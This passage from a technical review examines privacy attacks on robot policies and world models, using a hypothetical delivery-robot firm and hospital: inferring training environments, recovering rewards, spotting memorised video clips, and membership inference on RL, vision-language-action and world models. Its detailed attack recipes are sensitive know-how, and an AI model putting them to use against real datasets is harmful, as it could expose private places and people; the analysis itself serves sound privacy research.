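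3. Train a classifier to name a policy's training environment from those numbers.
4. Run the target in all $N$ environments and classify it.

They tried this on three simulated robots and a car-racing simulator.

| Task | Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-legged hopping robot | 6 | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| Two-legged running robot | 6 | 82.3% | 16.7% |
| Two-legged walking robot | 9 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
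| Car racing | 5 | 94.3% | 20.0% |

The candidates for each task were all set in the same place. The hopping and running robots varied in weight, joint friction or strength, and the road in the racing simulator varied in how slippery it was. Pan and colleagues suggest that friction could reveal the road's material or the weather during training. Their results don't show that the attack could distinguish a policy trained in a hospital from one trained in a chip factory.

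The classifier needs the whole pattern of rewards, because a policy doesn't always do best where it trained. The car trained on a normal road did equally well on normal, rough and very rough roads.

A driving system's performance may also reveal which real places it trained on. *Don't Test Where You Trained*, a 2026 paper, warns benchmark builders that geographic overlap between training and test data inflates the scores of end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving. If a system drives better on streets it trained on, someone who could run it on many streets might look for those where it does unusually well. That would suggest where the company had collected data, but it wouldn't produce a map of the street.

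### Why many environments fit one policy

Pan and colleagues call the recovery of transition dynamics ill-posed, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. For example, if a storeroom opens off a hospital corridor and leads nowhere else, a robot on its way to the lift should drive past the doorway whether the storeroom is deep or shallow, so the best actions in the corridor are the same in both cases. The rules about floor plans, such as that walls are exactly one cell thick, rule out many of the alternatives. Someone attacking a model trained on hospital data would know some rules too, such as that wards usually line up along corridors, but none as strict.

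A policy that generalises to new buildings should reveal less about the ones it trained in. In the extreme case, it would take the best action in any building, so $\pi_{\text{target}}(s) = \pi^*_T(s)$ in every state of every candidate $T$. Every map would then get the highest possible score, and the attacker would have no reason to prefer one. Pan and colleagues make the same argument informally, but they didn't test whether training on more maps defeats the attack. The inflated driving scores suggest that current driving systems are far from this extreme.

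Handling many goals is a different kind of generality, and it has the opposite effect. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a robot that could carry out any request in one hospital would be a good source of information about that hospital.

### Recovering the reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a known environment and looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. If Parcelwright's reward function penalised a robot for entering isolation rooms, recovering it would show where those rooms are. This problem is ill-posed too. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so an attacker needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

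Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, treated recovery of the reward as a privacy loss. They used 24 small grids, half 5 by 5 and half 10 by 10, in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The attacker knew the environment and the policy. A solver then looked for rewards that made the policy better than its alternatives by a large margin, and chose the one with the smallest total size.

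Prakash and colleagues tested whether differential privacy prevents the reward from being recovered. Differential privacy is a guarantee, set by a number $\epsilon$, that limits how much one record can change what a training procedure produces. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise during training. The researchers trained policies with eight private methods and nine values of $\epsilon$, from 0.1 to infinity (no noise), and measured the distance between the true and recovered rewards, taking a greater distance to mean better privacy. The distance did not depend on $\epsilon$, and they concluded that private training fails to protect the reward.

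Their data can also be interpreted in a less alarming way. For most of the methods, the noise had a standard deviation of 94,229 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, compared with 1 at $\epsilon = 10$. Noise that large should overwhelm the training signal and leave a policy that barely reflects the reward. If the recovered reward is still no further from the true reward than it is without noise, that distance may be a poor measure of what the attacker learns. One picture of a recovered reward correctly shows a bar of obstacles, but another marks a dead end as rewarding.

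The guarantee also limits only how well an attacker can distinguish two reward functions whose Euclidean distance is at most 1. It doesn't cover the general layout of rewards across a grid, which is what the attack is designed to recover.

### Three ways to get a picture out of a world model

An attacker has to infer a place from a policy's actions, but a world model with a decoder outputs images. People use the word "reconstruction" for three quite different results:

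- Reproducing a stored clip. The model generates a close copy of a training recording, such as one of a patient crossing the hospital lobby.
- Rebuilding an input. The attacker has the model's internal values for some recording and turns them back into an image. The recording need not come from the training data.
- Completing a place. The attacker supplies a view of a real corridor, and the model correctly draws what is around the corner because it trained on recordings made there.

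The hospital would probably worry most about someone using the model to complete a place from a partial view. A visitor could photograph the entrance to a closed ward and have the model show what is inside.

### Copied clips in video generators

Most evidence on copied clips comes from diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise step by step. Rahman, Perera and Patel found in *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) that these models sometimes replicate training data by combining memorised foregrounds and backgrounds. They took their examples from the models' project websites, so they couldn't estimate how often this happens.

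Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, measured the rate. They compared each generated video with training videos frame by frame, using a network called SSCD that detects copied images. With $G_i$ as the frames of the generated video and $T_j$ as those of a training video, the score is that of the best-matching pair:

$$\max_{i,\,j}\ \text{SSCD}(G_i, T_j)$$

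Chen, Liu and colleagues count a generated video as a copy if even one frame scores above 0.4, because a single frame can violate someone's privacy. They tested the score on 1,000 generated videos that people had labelled as copies or not, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.995.

They also looked for copied motion, since a person's way of walking can identify them. To find it, they compared optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each part of the image moves between frames. They counted motion as copied if the average similarity over three consecutive steps exceeded 0.5, and they excluded still scenes and simple camera pans.

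| Video generator | Training data | Outputs with a copied frame | Outputs with copied motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.93% | 22.68% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45.00% | 23.75% |

These rates are close to a worst case. Chen, Liu and colleagues prompted four of the generators with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a large public collection of captioned videos, because duplication is a known cause of memorisation. RaMViD takes no prompt and was trained on a much smaller dataset. A fleet's recordings also contain many near-duplicates, since a Parcelwright robot may pass the same nurses' station 20 times a day. But a trip that happened once is more like an ordinary WebVid clip than one of the most duplicated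 ones.

The motion test would need changes for a robot. When a camera moves forward, everything in the image spreads outwards from the centre, but the filter for camera pans detects only movement in one direction. The test might therefore count any two recordings of a robot driving down a corridor as copied motion.

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that the seven video generators they tested don't reproduce training videos pixel by pixel. They gave the models 1,000 captions from a filtered part of WebVid-10M and compared the outputs with the original videos. Average similarity was between 0.217 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the roughly 0.7 in earlier work on image generators. However, VideoCrafter2 sometimes generated watermarks from its training data.

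The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a low average similarity doesn't rule out copying. If 1% of outputs were perfect copies and the rest scored 0.24, the average would be only 0.248. VideoCrafter2 appears in both studies, and its average similarity was 0.252 in one and 0.27 in the other, where 3.93% of its outputs counted as copies. The studies computed similarity differently, so their averages aren't strictly comparable.

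*VidLeaks* (2026) reports that video generators are more likely to memorise distinctive frames or regions than entire sequences. For the hospital, leaking even one sharp frame of a patient's face would be serious. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) notes that almost all research on copying deals with still images, so these findings about video rest on a handful of studies.

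### Recognising a copy without the original

Chen, Liu and colleagues could confirm copies because they had the training videos. An outsider who gets a sharp picture of a ward from Parcelwright's simulator can't tell whether the ward exists. The study had the same problem with LaVie, which was also trained on 25 million private videos. The team couldn't check whether it copies those too.

The source of a copied image can also be unclear. ModelScope starts from Stable Diffusion, and 15.40% of its outputs matched images from Stable Diffusion's training data when it was given prompts known to trigger copying. If Parcelwright's model started from a public video generator, a memorised corridor might come from the public data.

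There is a way to spot likely copies without the originals. A diffusion model predicts the noise to remove at each step, and it can do so with or without the prompt. With $x_t$ as the noisy video at step $t$, $p$ as the prompt and $\varnothing$ as an empty prompt, Chen, Liu and colleagues start from the size of the difference:

$$m_t = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\|$$

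If the model has memorised a clip for a prompt, the prompt pushes the output towards that clip regardless of the starting noise, and $m_t$ is unusually large. The team computed $m_t$ for each frame and kept the largest value. This maximum, averaged over all 50 steps, identified copied frames with an AUC of 0.978. The first step alone gave an AUC of 0.892.

The test was proposed as a defence, so that a service can stop before it outputs a copy. But someone who stole the weights could use it to pick out the clips most likely to be real. Someone with only query access could instead repeat a request and look for outputs that hardly change. In Parcelwright's simulator, opening frames and actions would replace the prompt, and nobody seems to have tried the test in that setting.

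An attacker who has a realistic street scene may be able to use another model to locate it. Potter and colleagues tested 19 video-interpreting models on 200 real driving clips and scored their guesses of the state, city and postal code. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, did best, scoring around 60 out of 100, and larger models tended to score higher.

### What experiments on world models show

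The closest result to extracting a copied clip from a world model is in Ng's *Imagined Memorisation*, which tested DreamerV3 and IRIS on Atari games. Given the opening of a Ms. Pac-Man recording and the actions that followed, IRIS reconstructed the rest much more accurately when the recording was in its training data, so the reconstruction error was a strong membership signal. But the attacker has to supply part of the recording, and the game uses the same few mazes every time, so an accurate continuation needn't be a copy of one recording. Nobody seems to have extracted a recognisable clip from a world model trained on data from a real fleet.

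Some world models, such as DreamerV3, have a decoder that rebuilds the input at every training step. The inversion attacks on encoders rebuild inputs without the owner's decoder. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, which learns without reconstructing pixels, so an attacker would have to build a decoder, as with JEPA. An attacker may not need an image to learn what is in a scene. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained simple linear readouts on the internal values of IRIS and of DIAMOND, a diffusion-based world model. On the Atari games Breakout and Pong, the readouts recovered the positions of objects and the score. The equivalent for Parcelwright would be to read the positions of people and beds from a leaked latent state.

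No experiment seems to have shown that a world model can complete a real place from its training data. For a different purpose, *Memorizon* (2026) tests world models on new routes through scenes from their training data and compares the generated frames with the true ones. One variant, without the retrieval step, had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.48 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 27% of the full brightness range. That is a poor match, but the measure also penalises a correct room drawn from a slightly wrong angle. The important question for privacy is whether a model trained on a place draws it better than a similar model that never was.

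A problem in driving simulators gives some reason to doubt that a model's weights store places reliably. *ZYT-World* (2026) explains that once a place drops out of the model's limited history, a later visit is "redrawn from the generative prior", so the street may look different the second time. The system therefore has a separate memory for details of particular places. The problem concerns places that appeared earlier in the same simulation, however, and a redrawn street could still resemble one from the training data.

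### Parmar's claim about training observations

Parmar states the threat far more confidently, writing that attackers can reconstruct training observations by running a dynamics model backwards or querying it systematically. He supports this with an article on inversion attacks and data protection law and a survey of inversion attacks on deep neural networks. Neither has world models in its title, and Parmar's own experiments don't test reconstruction.

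Running a dynamics model backwards generally wouldn't recover its training data. Suppose the trolley with the rule $p' = p + 0.2v$ and $v' = 0.9v + 0.5a$ is now at position 1 with velocity 0.9, and nobody pushed it. Reversing the rule gives position 0.8 and velocity 1 one step earlier. It also gives a definite answer for any other position and velocity, including ones that no trolley had during training. The rule describes how trolleys move, and its six coefficients are too few to store recordings of particular trips.

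A video model with billions of parameters has room to memorise recordings. Systematic querying is roughly how Chen, Liu and colleagues found copied clips, but they started with captions from the training data. An attacker targeting Parcelwright's simulator would have to find opening frames that trigger a memorised recording, and the best source of those frames is the building the attacker wants to see.

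## Can one tell whether a trajectory was used to train a policy?

The hospital that left Parcelwright in March wants to know whether Parcelwright trained the June policy on its trips. It already has logs of those trips, so it doesn't need the model to produce a picture of its wards. In experiments on this kind of question, results have ranged from no better than guessing to nearly certain. They are clearest for vision-language-action models fine-tuned on about 200 demonstrations and poorest for reinforcement learning on large datasets.

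### How a trajectory differs from an image

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) explain why attacks on image classifiers don't transfer directly to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each image has a correct label, so an attacker can check how confidently the classifier predicts it. A policy learns from rewards instead, and several actions may be equally good. Each trajectory the policy produces also reflects the whole training set, so it doesn't correspond to any one training record. And many algorithms break trajectories into transitions and train on them in random order, so the policy never learns from a trajectory as a sequence.

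On the other hand, a trajectory gives the attacker many chances to find evidence. Suppose an attack computes a score for each step, and the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, but the members' mean is higher by $d$ standard deviations. The AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the attacker averages the scores over $T$ steps, and any two steps have correlation $c$, the gap becomes

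$$d_T = d\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\,c}}$$

If $d = 0.2$, a single step gives an AUC of 0.56. With 100 independent steps, the gap grows to 2 and the AUC to 0.92. If those steps instead have a correlation of 0.1, the AUC is only 0.67, and adding any number of steps would barely improve it. A robot that waits two minutes for a lift records 600 steps, but they are so similar that an attacker may learn little more from them than from a single step.

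### Early attacks on simulated robots

Gomrokchi and colleagues tested policies for three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They trained the policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning. Offline methods learn only from a fixed set of recordings, and this one favours actions similar to those in the recordings.

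Their attack runs as follows:

1. Collect trajectories in the same environment and train a shadow policy on them.
2. Run the shadow policy and record what it does.
3. Pair each new recording with a training trajectory that began in the same state. Keep only the actions, and cut or extend both sequences to the same length.
4. Make other pairs using trajectories that the shadow policy didn't train on.
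5. Train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair, then apply it to the target policy's recordings and the trajectory in question.

They also tested groups of 50 trajectories, for cases where a whole collection of recordings belongs to one person. The table gives the share of correct answers; guessing would score 50%.

| Robot | One trajectory, at most 10 steps | One trajectory, longest limit | Group, longest limit |
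| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 67% | 84% (500 steps) | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 55% | 81% (200 steps) | 96% |
| Ant | 62% | 79% (200 steps) | 98% |

The abstract reports accuracy above 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups on all three robots, but only Hopper reaches 84% in the detailed results. Longer trajectories gave better accuracy, but they also produced better policies, so the extra evidence may not fully explain the improvement. Accuracy was lower for small groups than for single trajectories. The group classifier had a different design, and on HalfCheetah it needed at least 25 trajectories to match the single-trajectory accuracy.

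Gomrokchi and colleagues also trained the classifier on sequences assembled from randomly chosen steps. Its accuracy dropped significantly on all three robots. In both cases the policy had trained on its transitions in random order, so its behaviour must have carried some trace of their original order.

A later test casts doubt on how much this attack can do. In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of classifier to policies trained on random halves of one dataset, with the other half as non-members. Across four offline algorithms and three tasks, accuracy on test data was between 45% and 48% in all 12 cases, no better than guessing. Du and colleagues suggest that two halves of one dataset are so similar that the resulting policies behave alike. The earlier classifier may therefore have depended on broader differences between batches of data, such as how they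 were collected.

### Predicted reward as a fingerprint

Du and colleagues designed a method for someone who owns a dataset and suspects that another company has trained a policy on it. The owner can query the policy but can't collect new data from the environment. Their three-step audit uses predicted cumulative reward, the total reward a policy is expected to receive from a given step onwards, as a fingerprint of the dataset.

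First, the owner trains two things on the dataset: a critic network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the cumulative reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a set of shadow policies that differ only in their random seeds. The critic learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the recorded reward and $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The prediction at each step should equal the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step.

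Next, the owner gives every policy the states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ of the trajectory in question and asks the critic to value the actions they choose. This produces one sequence of numbers per policy:

$$q^{\pi} = \big(Q(s_1, \pi(s_1)),\, \dots,\, Q(s_T, \pi(s_T))\big)$$

Finally, the owner averages the shadow policies' sequences and measures how far each policy's sequence is from that average. If the suspect's distance $d_s$ is an outlier, the owner concludes that the suspect didn't train on the trajectory. Grubbs' test, a standard check for a single outlier, uses

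$$G = \frac{|d_s - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the distances. With 15 shadow policies and one suspect, the cut-off at a significance level of 1% is about 2.75.

This test treats a policy as trained on the data unless its behaviour is unusual enough to clear it. Du and colleagues describe a significance level of 0.1% as 99.9% confidence in the result, but that level limits only the chance of clearing a policy that did train on the trajectory. It does not limit false accusations, and a stricter level makes any policy harder to clear. For one algorithm on a simulated two-legged walker, the share of innocent cases that the audit correctly cleared fell by more than ten percentage points when they made the level stricter.

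They tested the audit on a simulated moon lander, the two-legged walker and Ant. For each task, they collected five datasets with five different policies and trained 30 offline policies on each dataset. With their preferred distance measure, the audit correctly identified between 95.0% and 99.9% of the trajectories that a suspect policy had been trained on. It wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of unused trajectories in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and algorithm, and 11.7% in the other, although the abstract reports a maximum of 2.88%.

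The innocent suspects had all trained on datasets collected by a different policy. The audit therefore shows that training on different datasets produces distinguishable behaviour, which is easier to detect than the use of one trajectory among others from the same source. A test on public HalfCheetah datasets was easier still, because the four datasets came from data collectors of very different skill. The audit caught more than 95% of used trajectories and made no false accusations, but policies that simply imitated the datasets earned average rewards of about 12,600, 4,200, zero and −430, so almost any measure of behaviour would have separated them.

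If all of Parcelwright's robots drive the same way, a hospital's trips may not affect the policy in such a distinctive way. The hospital would also need the reward for each step, which a log given to a customer might not include.

### Why loss says little in offline reinforcement learning

The simplest attack, which looks for unusually low loss on a record, seems to fail on offline policies. In *TRAJDELETER*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) found only a minimal difference in loss between trajectories that a policy had trained on and those it hadn't, and judged loss unsuitable for an audit. This is probably because the policy learns to collect reward rather than to copy the recording closely, so it can depart from a recorded action when it rates another more highly.

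Gong, Li and colleagues built TrajAuditor to check whether a trajectory still influenced a policy after its owner removed it. TrajAuditor still uses predicted reward, but it makes the shadow policies by training the original policy a little further. It also adds a little noise to the recorded states, which gives several sequences per shadow policy. On three simulated robots, it achieved an average F1 score of 0.87 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of relevant trajectories caught. TrajAuditor took 97.8% less time than training shadow policies from scratch.

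They say TrajAuditor isn't a membership inference attack, because whoever runs it must have a policy known to have been trained on the trajectory. Parcelwright, unlike the hospital, has such a policy and could use the tool to check its own work after the hospital leaves.

### Vision-language-action models

A policy that learns by imitation has a recorded action to match at every step, which again gives the attacker something like a label. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this to attack three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0-fast, output each action as a series of tokens, as a language model does with text. The third, π0.5, is the model from the watermark experiment and generates actions starting from random noise.

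For each model, Peng and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four parts (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). They fine-tuned the model on half of the trajectories in each part, between 190 and 226, and kept the other half as non-members. Both halves came from the same source, and because each trajectory went entirely into one half, no non-member step was adjacent to a nearly identical member step. This makes the design stricter than the one used for the reward fingerprint.

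Let $o_t$ be the image at step $t$, $x$ the instruction, $a_t$ the recorded action and $\hat{a}_t = f(o_t, x)$ the action that the model chooses. The main attack scores a step by the action error:

$$s_{\text{error}} = -\|\hat{a}_t - a_t\|_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over all parts of the action, such as the arm's movement in each direction. The minus sign gives closer matches higher scores. Suppose a recorded action moves the arm 0.30 forward and 0.10 left. A model that outputs 0.29 and 0.10 scores −0.01, and one that outputs 0.20 and 0.15 scores −0.15.

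For a whole trajectory, the attacker can average this score over all the steps. Two other scores use only the model's own actions. Let $b_t = \hat{a}_t - \hat{a}_{t-1}$ be the change in the action from one step to the next. The first score measures smoothness, by how small these changes are on average:

$$s_{\text{smooth}} = -\frac{\|b_2\|_2 + \|b_3\|_2 + \dots + \|b_T\|_2}{T-1}$$

The second measures curvature, by how little the change itself changes:

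$$s_{\text{curv}} = -\frac{\|b_3 - b_2\|_2 + \dots + \|b_T - b_{T-1}\|_2}{T-2}$$

The subscript 2 means Euclidean distance. For a one-dimensional action, a model that outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at four successive steps has a smoothness score of −0.1 and a curvature score of 0. If it outputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 instead, the scores fall to about −0.17 and −0.3. Peng and colleagues expected a model to act more steadily on images from its training data.

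They compared these scores with two that require the model's probabilities: the probability the model assigns to the recorded action, and its confidence in its own predicted action. The table shows single-step results averaged over the four parts of LIBERO, each with 10,000 member and 10,000 non-member steps.

| Score for one step | OpenVLA: AUC | OpenVLA: TPR at 1% FPR | π0-fast: AUC | π0-fast: TPR at 1% FPR |
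| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action error | 0.923 | 70.2% | 0.973 | 72.7% |
| Likelihood of the recorded action | 0.809 | 15.8% | 1.000 | 99.8% |
| Confidence | 0.842 | 20.0% | 0.684 | 10.9% |
| Confidence, with a generic instruction | 0.501 | 0.9% | 0.536 | 2.3% |

On OpenVLA, an attacker who sees only the actions is better at telling whether a trajectory was used in training than one who uses the probabilities. This is unusual, because a model's final output normally contains less information than its probabilities. A robot's action is a short list of precise numbers, and training pushes those numbers directly towards the recorded ones.

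Peng and colleagues also varied how finely OpenVLA divides each part of an action. When they increased the number of divisions from 64 to 512, the AUC of the likelihood score fell from 0.913 to 0.761, while the AUC of the action error stayed between 0.902 and 0.929. A company that checked only the likelihood of the recorded tokens might wrongly conclude that finer divisions had made its model safer.

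### Whole trajectories

The attacks were stronger when the attacker could use a whole trajectory, but their strength varied greatly across the three models. The table again shows the average AUC over the four parts of LIBERO.

| Score for a whole trajectory | OpenVLA | π0-fast | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average action error | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Smoothness | 0.999 | 0.608 | 0.574 |
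| Curvature | 0.999 | 0.720 | 0.642 |

On OpenVLA, smoothness alone almost perfectly separated members from non-members. On π0-fast, the AUC for smoothness and curvature ranged from 0.55 to 0.77 across the four parts, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the two scores identified about 4% and 10% of members, so smooth movement alone isn't a general sign of membership. The scores may work less well on π0-fast because it encodes a short stretch of movement as a unit, which could make its actions smooth whether or not it has trained on the images.

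Averaging action error over a trajectory on π0-fast left the AUC at 0.973 but raised the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate from 73% to 97%. The detailed figures suggest that in the Spatial part, 98 of the 100 member trajectories scored higher than every non-member, while the other two outscored non-members in only about four of their 200 comparisons. The average hides these two failures, and an auditor who tested either trajectory would confidently but wrongly conclude that the policy was not trained on it.

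The small number of trajectories also limits what these results can show. Peng and colleagues tested 100 members and 100 non-members per part and reported the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With only 100 non-members, meeting that rate requires zero false positives, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In the earlier example of the hospital's 10,000 archived trips, a 3% rate would wrongly flag 297 trips and correctly flag at most 100.

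Peng and colleagues define a trajectory as a member if at least a chosen share of its steps was in the training data. That definition would matter at Parcelwright, which might train on the part of a trip recorded in the crowded lobby and discard the part from the empty corridors. In their experiments, each trajectory was entirely in or entirely out of the training data, so the results don't show how well the average works on a partly used trip.

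### How quickly the leak appears

The team also measured the leak at different points during OpenVLA's training on the Spatial part. Before fine-tuning, single-step action error had an AUC of 0.505, as expected of a model that hadn't yet trained on any of the trajectories.

| Training steps | AUC of the action error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.801 |
| 3,000 | 0.913 |
| 5,000 and later | 0.92 to 0.93 |

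The arm succeeded at 60% of its tasks after 1,000 steps and at about 70% later. Stopping training early would therefore have reduced the leak but also left the arm less skilled.

Each training step used 128 examples, and the Spatial half had 216 trajectories. If a trajectory has 150 steps, the model had gone through the data roughly four times after 1,000 training steps and roughly 100 times by the end of the full 25,000. The leak was already substantial after the first few passes.

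Repetition on this scale may explain why these attacks succeed when loss reveals so little about whether a trajectory was used in offline reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) adds another possible reason, for robot policies that generate actions by removing noise. These policies take images as input but output actions with only a few dimensions, so a large network can store the recorded action for each image. The paper considers such memorisation a plausible explanation for why these policies do so well in familiar situations.

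Training a policy by imitation doesn't necessarily make its training trajectories identifiable. Du and colleagues trained policies on random halves of a dataset, some by pure imitation, and the classifier failed on those too. But their networks were much smaller and trained on far more data, with between 500,000 and two million transitions per dataset, and the classifier classified pairs of whole action sequences instead of measuring the error at each step. Nobody seems to have varied the attack and the amount of data separately, so it isn't clear how much each affects the result.

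### What the attacker must already hold

Peng and colleagues call the action error a black-box attack because it doesn't use the model's probabilities or weights. It still requires a good deal:

- the recorded camera images
- the instruction that went with them
- the recorded actions, for the action error but not for smoothness or curvature
- a way to feed the images to the model and read the actions that it chooses

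The instruction seems essential for at least some of the attacks. When the team replaced it with "What action should the robot take?", the confidence-based attack fell to chance on OpenVLA and close to chance on π0-fast. They didn't report the same test for the attack based on action error.

Someone who films a robot in a lobby can't meet these conditions, because the robot responds to live camera input. A technician with a Parcelwright robot on a bench could, but would also have to replay each trip from the beginning if the policy depends on a memory of earlier steps.

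The hospital's ability to test whether a trajectory was used in training depends on which records it has. If Parcelwright gave it complete logs, it has the images, destinations and wheel commands, and needs only access to a robot. If it has only footage from its ceiling cameras, it has nothing it can feed to the policy. The best-placed attackers are former employees, suppliers of recordings and the people who steered the robots during demonstrations.

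For demonstrations, a positive result can also reveal information about a person. In their survey of robot security, Gong and colleagues describe how a policy adapted to one user can encode that person's motor style, skill level or preferences. An attacker who links a demonstration to a model may therefore learn who helped train it.

The attacker also has to decide how small an error justifies an accusation. The hospital could set this threshold using trips that Parcelwright can't have trained on, such as those made after the policy's release, as long as the corridors and the robots haven't changed in the meantime.

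### Lessons from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Peng and colleagues' models learned to copy recorded actions. A policy trained inside a world model like DreamerV3 learns from that model's rollouts instead, so the recorded actions may leave little trace in it. No published test seems to cover this case, but there is a similar one in language models.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model receives a problem, writes several answers and learns from a program that marks them right or wrong. The training data has no worked solutions to imitate. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which problems a model had trained on. They used two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics.

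Ordinary loss tests, which measure the probability a model assigns to a reference answer, barely worked, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.58. DIBA, the team's own method, reached between 0.71 and 0.84. It samples several answers to the problem from the model before and after reinforcement learning, then measures two kinds of change in the model's behaviour.

One is the change in how often the answers are correct. The other is how far the model's word choices have moved. If $r$ is the probability of a token before training divided by its probability after, the method adds

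$$r - \ln r - 1$$

for each token and takes the average. This is zero if the probability hasn't changed and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has doubled has $r = 0.5$ and contributes about 0.19.

DIBA works best on problems that the model was still learning to solve. The training algorithm explains why. In one of the two algorithms tested, the model learns from each answer in proportion to its advantage,

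$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is now the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all answers to the same problem. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model almost nothing. On problems that the model could already solve every time, DIBA's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. On those where training changed the results, it was between 0.77 and 0.94.

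If the same holds for robots, a trip down an empty corridor that the policy could already manage would leave hardly any trace, while a difficult turn in a crowded lobby would leave more.

DIBA also requires more than the hospital could easily get: the model's probabilities, a copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, a program that marks the answers, and some examples with known membership. The earlier copy is public if a company starts from a public model, but the starting point of Parcelwright's policy would be private. Even with all four, DIBA caught only 7% to 15% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

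Other work on language models suggests the same. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a case study with 64 member problems among 640 used for training. Reinforcement learning changed the model's loss on members and non-members alike, so tests based on likelihood had little to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced what it calls the first benchmark for this kind of test. *LaRA* (2026) looks for members in the model's internal layers instead of its outputs, but it compares only 30 members with 30 non-members per model.

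Attacks work better when a second model corrects each step, as in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own answers and a larger teacher shows it what to change. *Leaky Students* (2026) attacked a student with 1.7 billion parameters by scoring newly written answers against eight reference models. The AUC was about 0.90 to 0.92 with answers from the student, its teacher or two other models, and 0.857 with answers from the student's untrained version. An attacker can therefore get these results without recovering the answers the student wrote during training.

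## Can one tell whether a recording was used to train the world model itself?

The hospital might learn more by testing Parcelwright's June world model than its June policy, because the world model was trained directly on the recorded trips, while a policy trained on the world model's rollouts may retain little information about them. As of late 2026, Ng's workshop paper seems to be the only published study of membership tests on world models of this kind, and two of its tests gave opposite results for the same model.

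### Three tests on DreamerV3 and IRIS

Ng ran three tests on DreamerV3 and IRIS across four Atari games. The first measures how well a model can rebuild a recording from its opening:

1. Encode the first few frames of the recording.
2. Give the model the actions that came next, and let it predict the following $H$ frames without any more of the recording.
3. Compare the predicted frames with the recorded ones. A small error suggests a member.

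With $x$ as the recorded frames and $\hat{x}$ as the predicted ones, a simple version of the error is

$$E_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \|\hat{x}_{t+k} - x_{t+k}\|^2$$

Ng used rollouts of 15 to 45 frames.

The second test uses the dynamics model's training loss, which can be computed without the decoder. The model receives the real recording at every step, so its errors don't build up. In IRIS, this loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded tokens, given the earlier tokens and actions. The natural counterpart in DreamerV3 is the divergence between the state inferred with the observation and the state predicted without it. DreamerV3's training stops reducing that divergence once it falls below 1 nat, which may make the test less sensitive.

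In the third test, which Ng calls adversarial-action divergence, the attacker chooses the actions. One way to run such a test is to start two rollouts from the same opening, one with the recorded actions and one with actions chosen to change the prediction as much as possible, and measure how far they diverge. A model that has memorised what followed the opening might respond to new actions differently from one that has only learned the rules of the game.

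Reconstruction worked best on IRIS trained on Ms. Pac-Man, with an AUC of 0.999. It identified 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The members' errors averaged 4.76 standard deviations below the non-members', so the two groups hardly overlapped. The study's two abstracts give different horizons for the 0.999 AUC, 30 frames in one and 45 in the other.

The AUC was only 0.682 on DreamerV3 trained on Krull. If both groups' errors follow bell curves with the same spread, their means differ by about 0.67 standard deviations, and the test would catch only about 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

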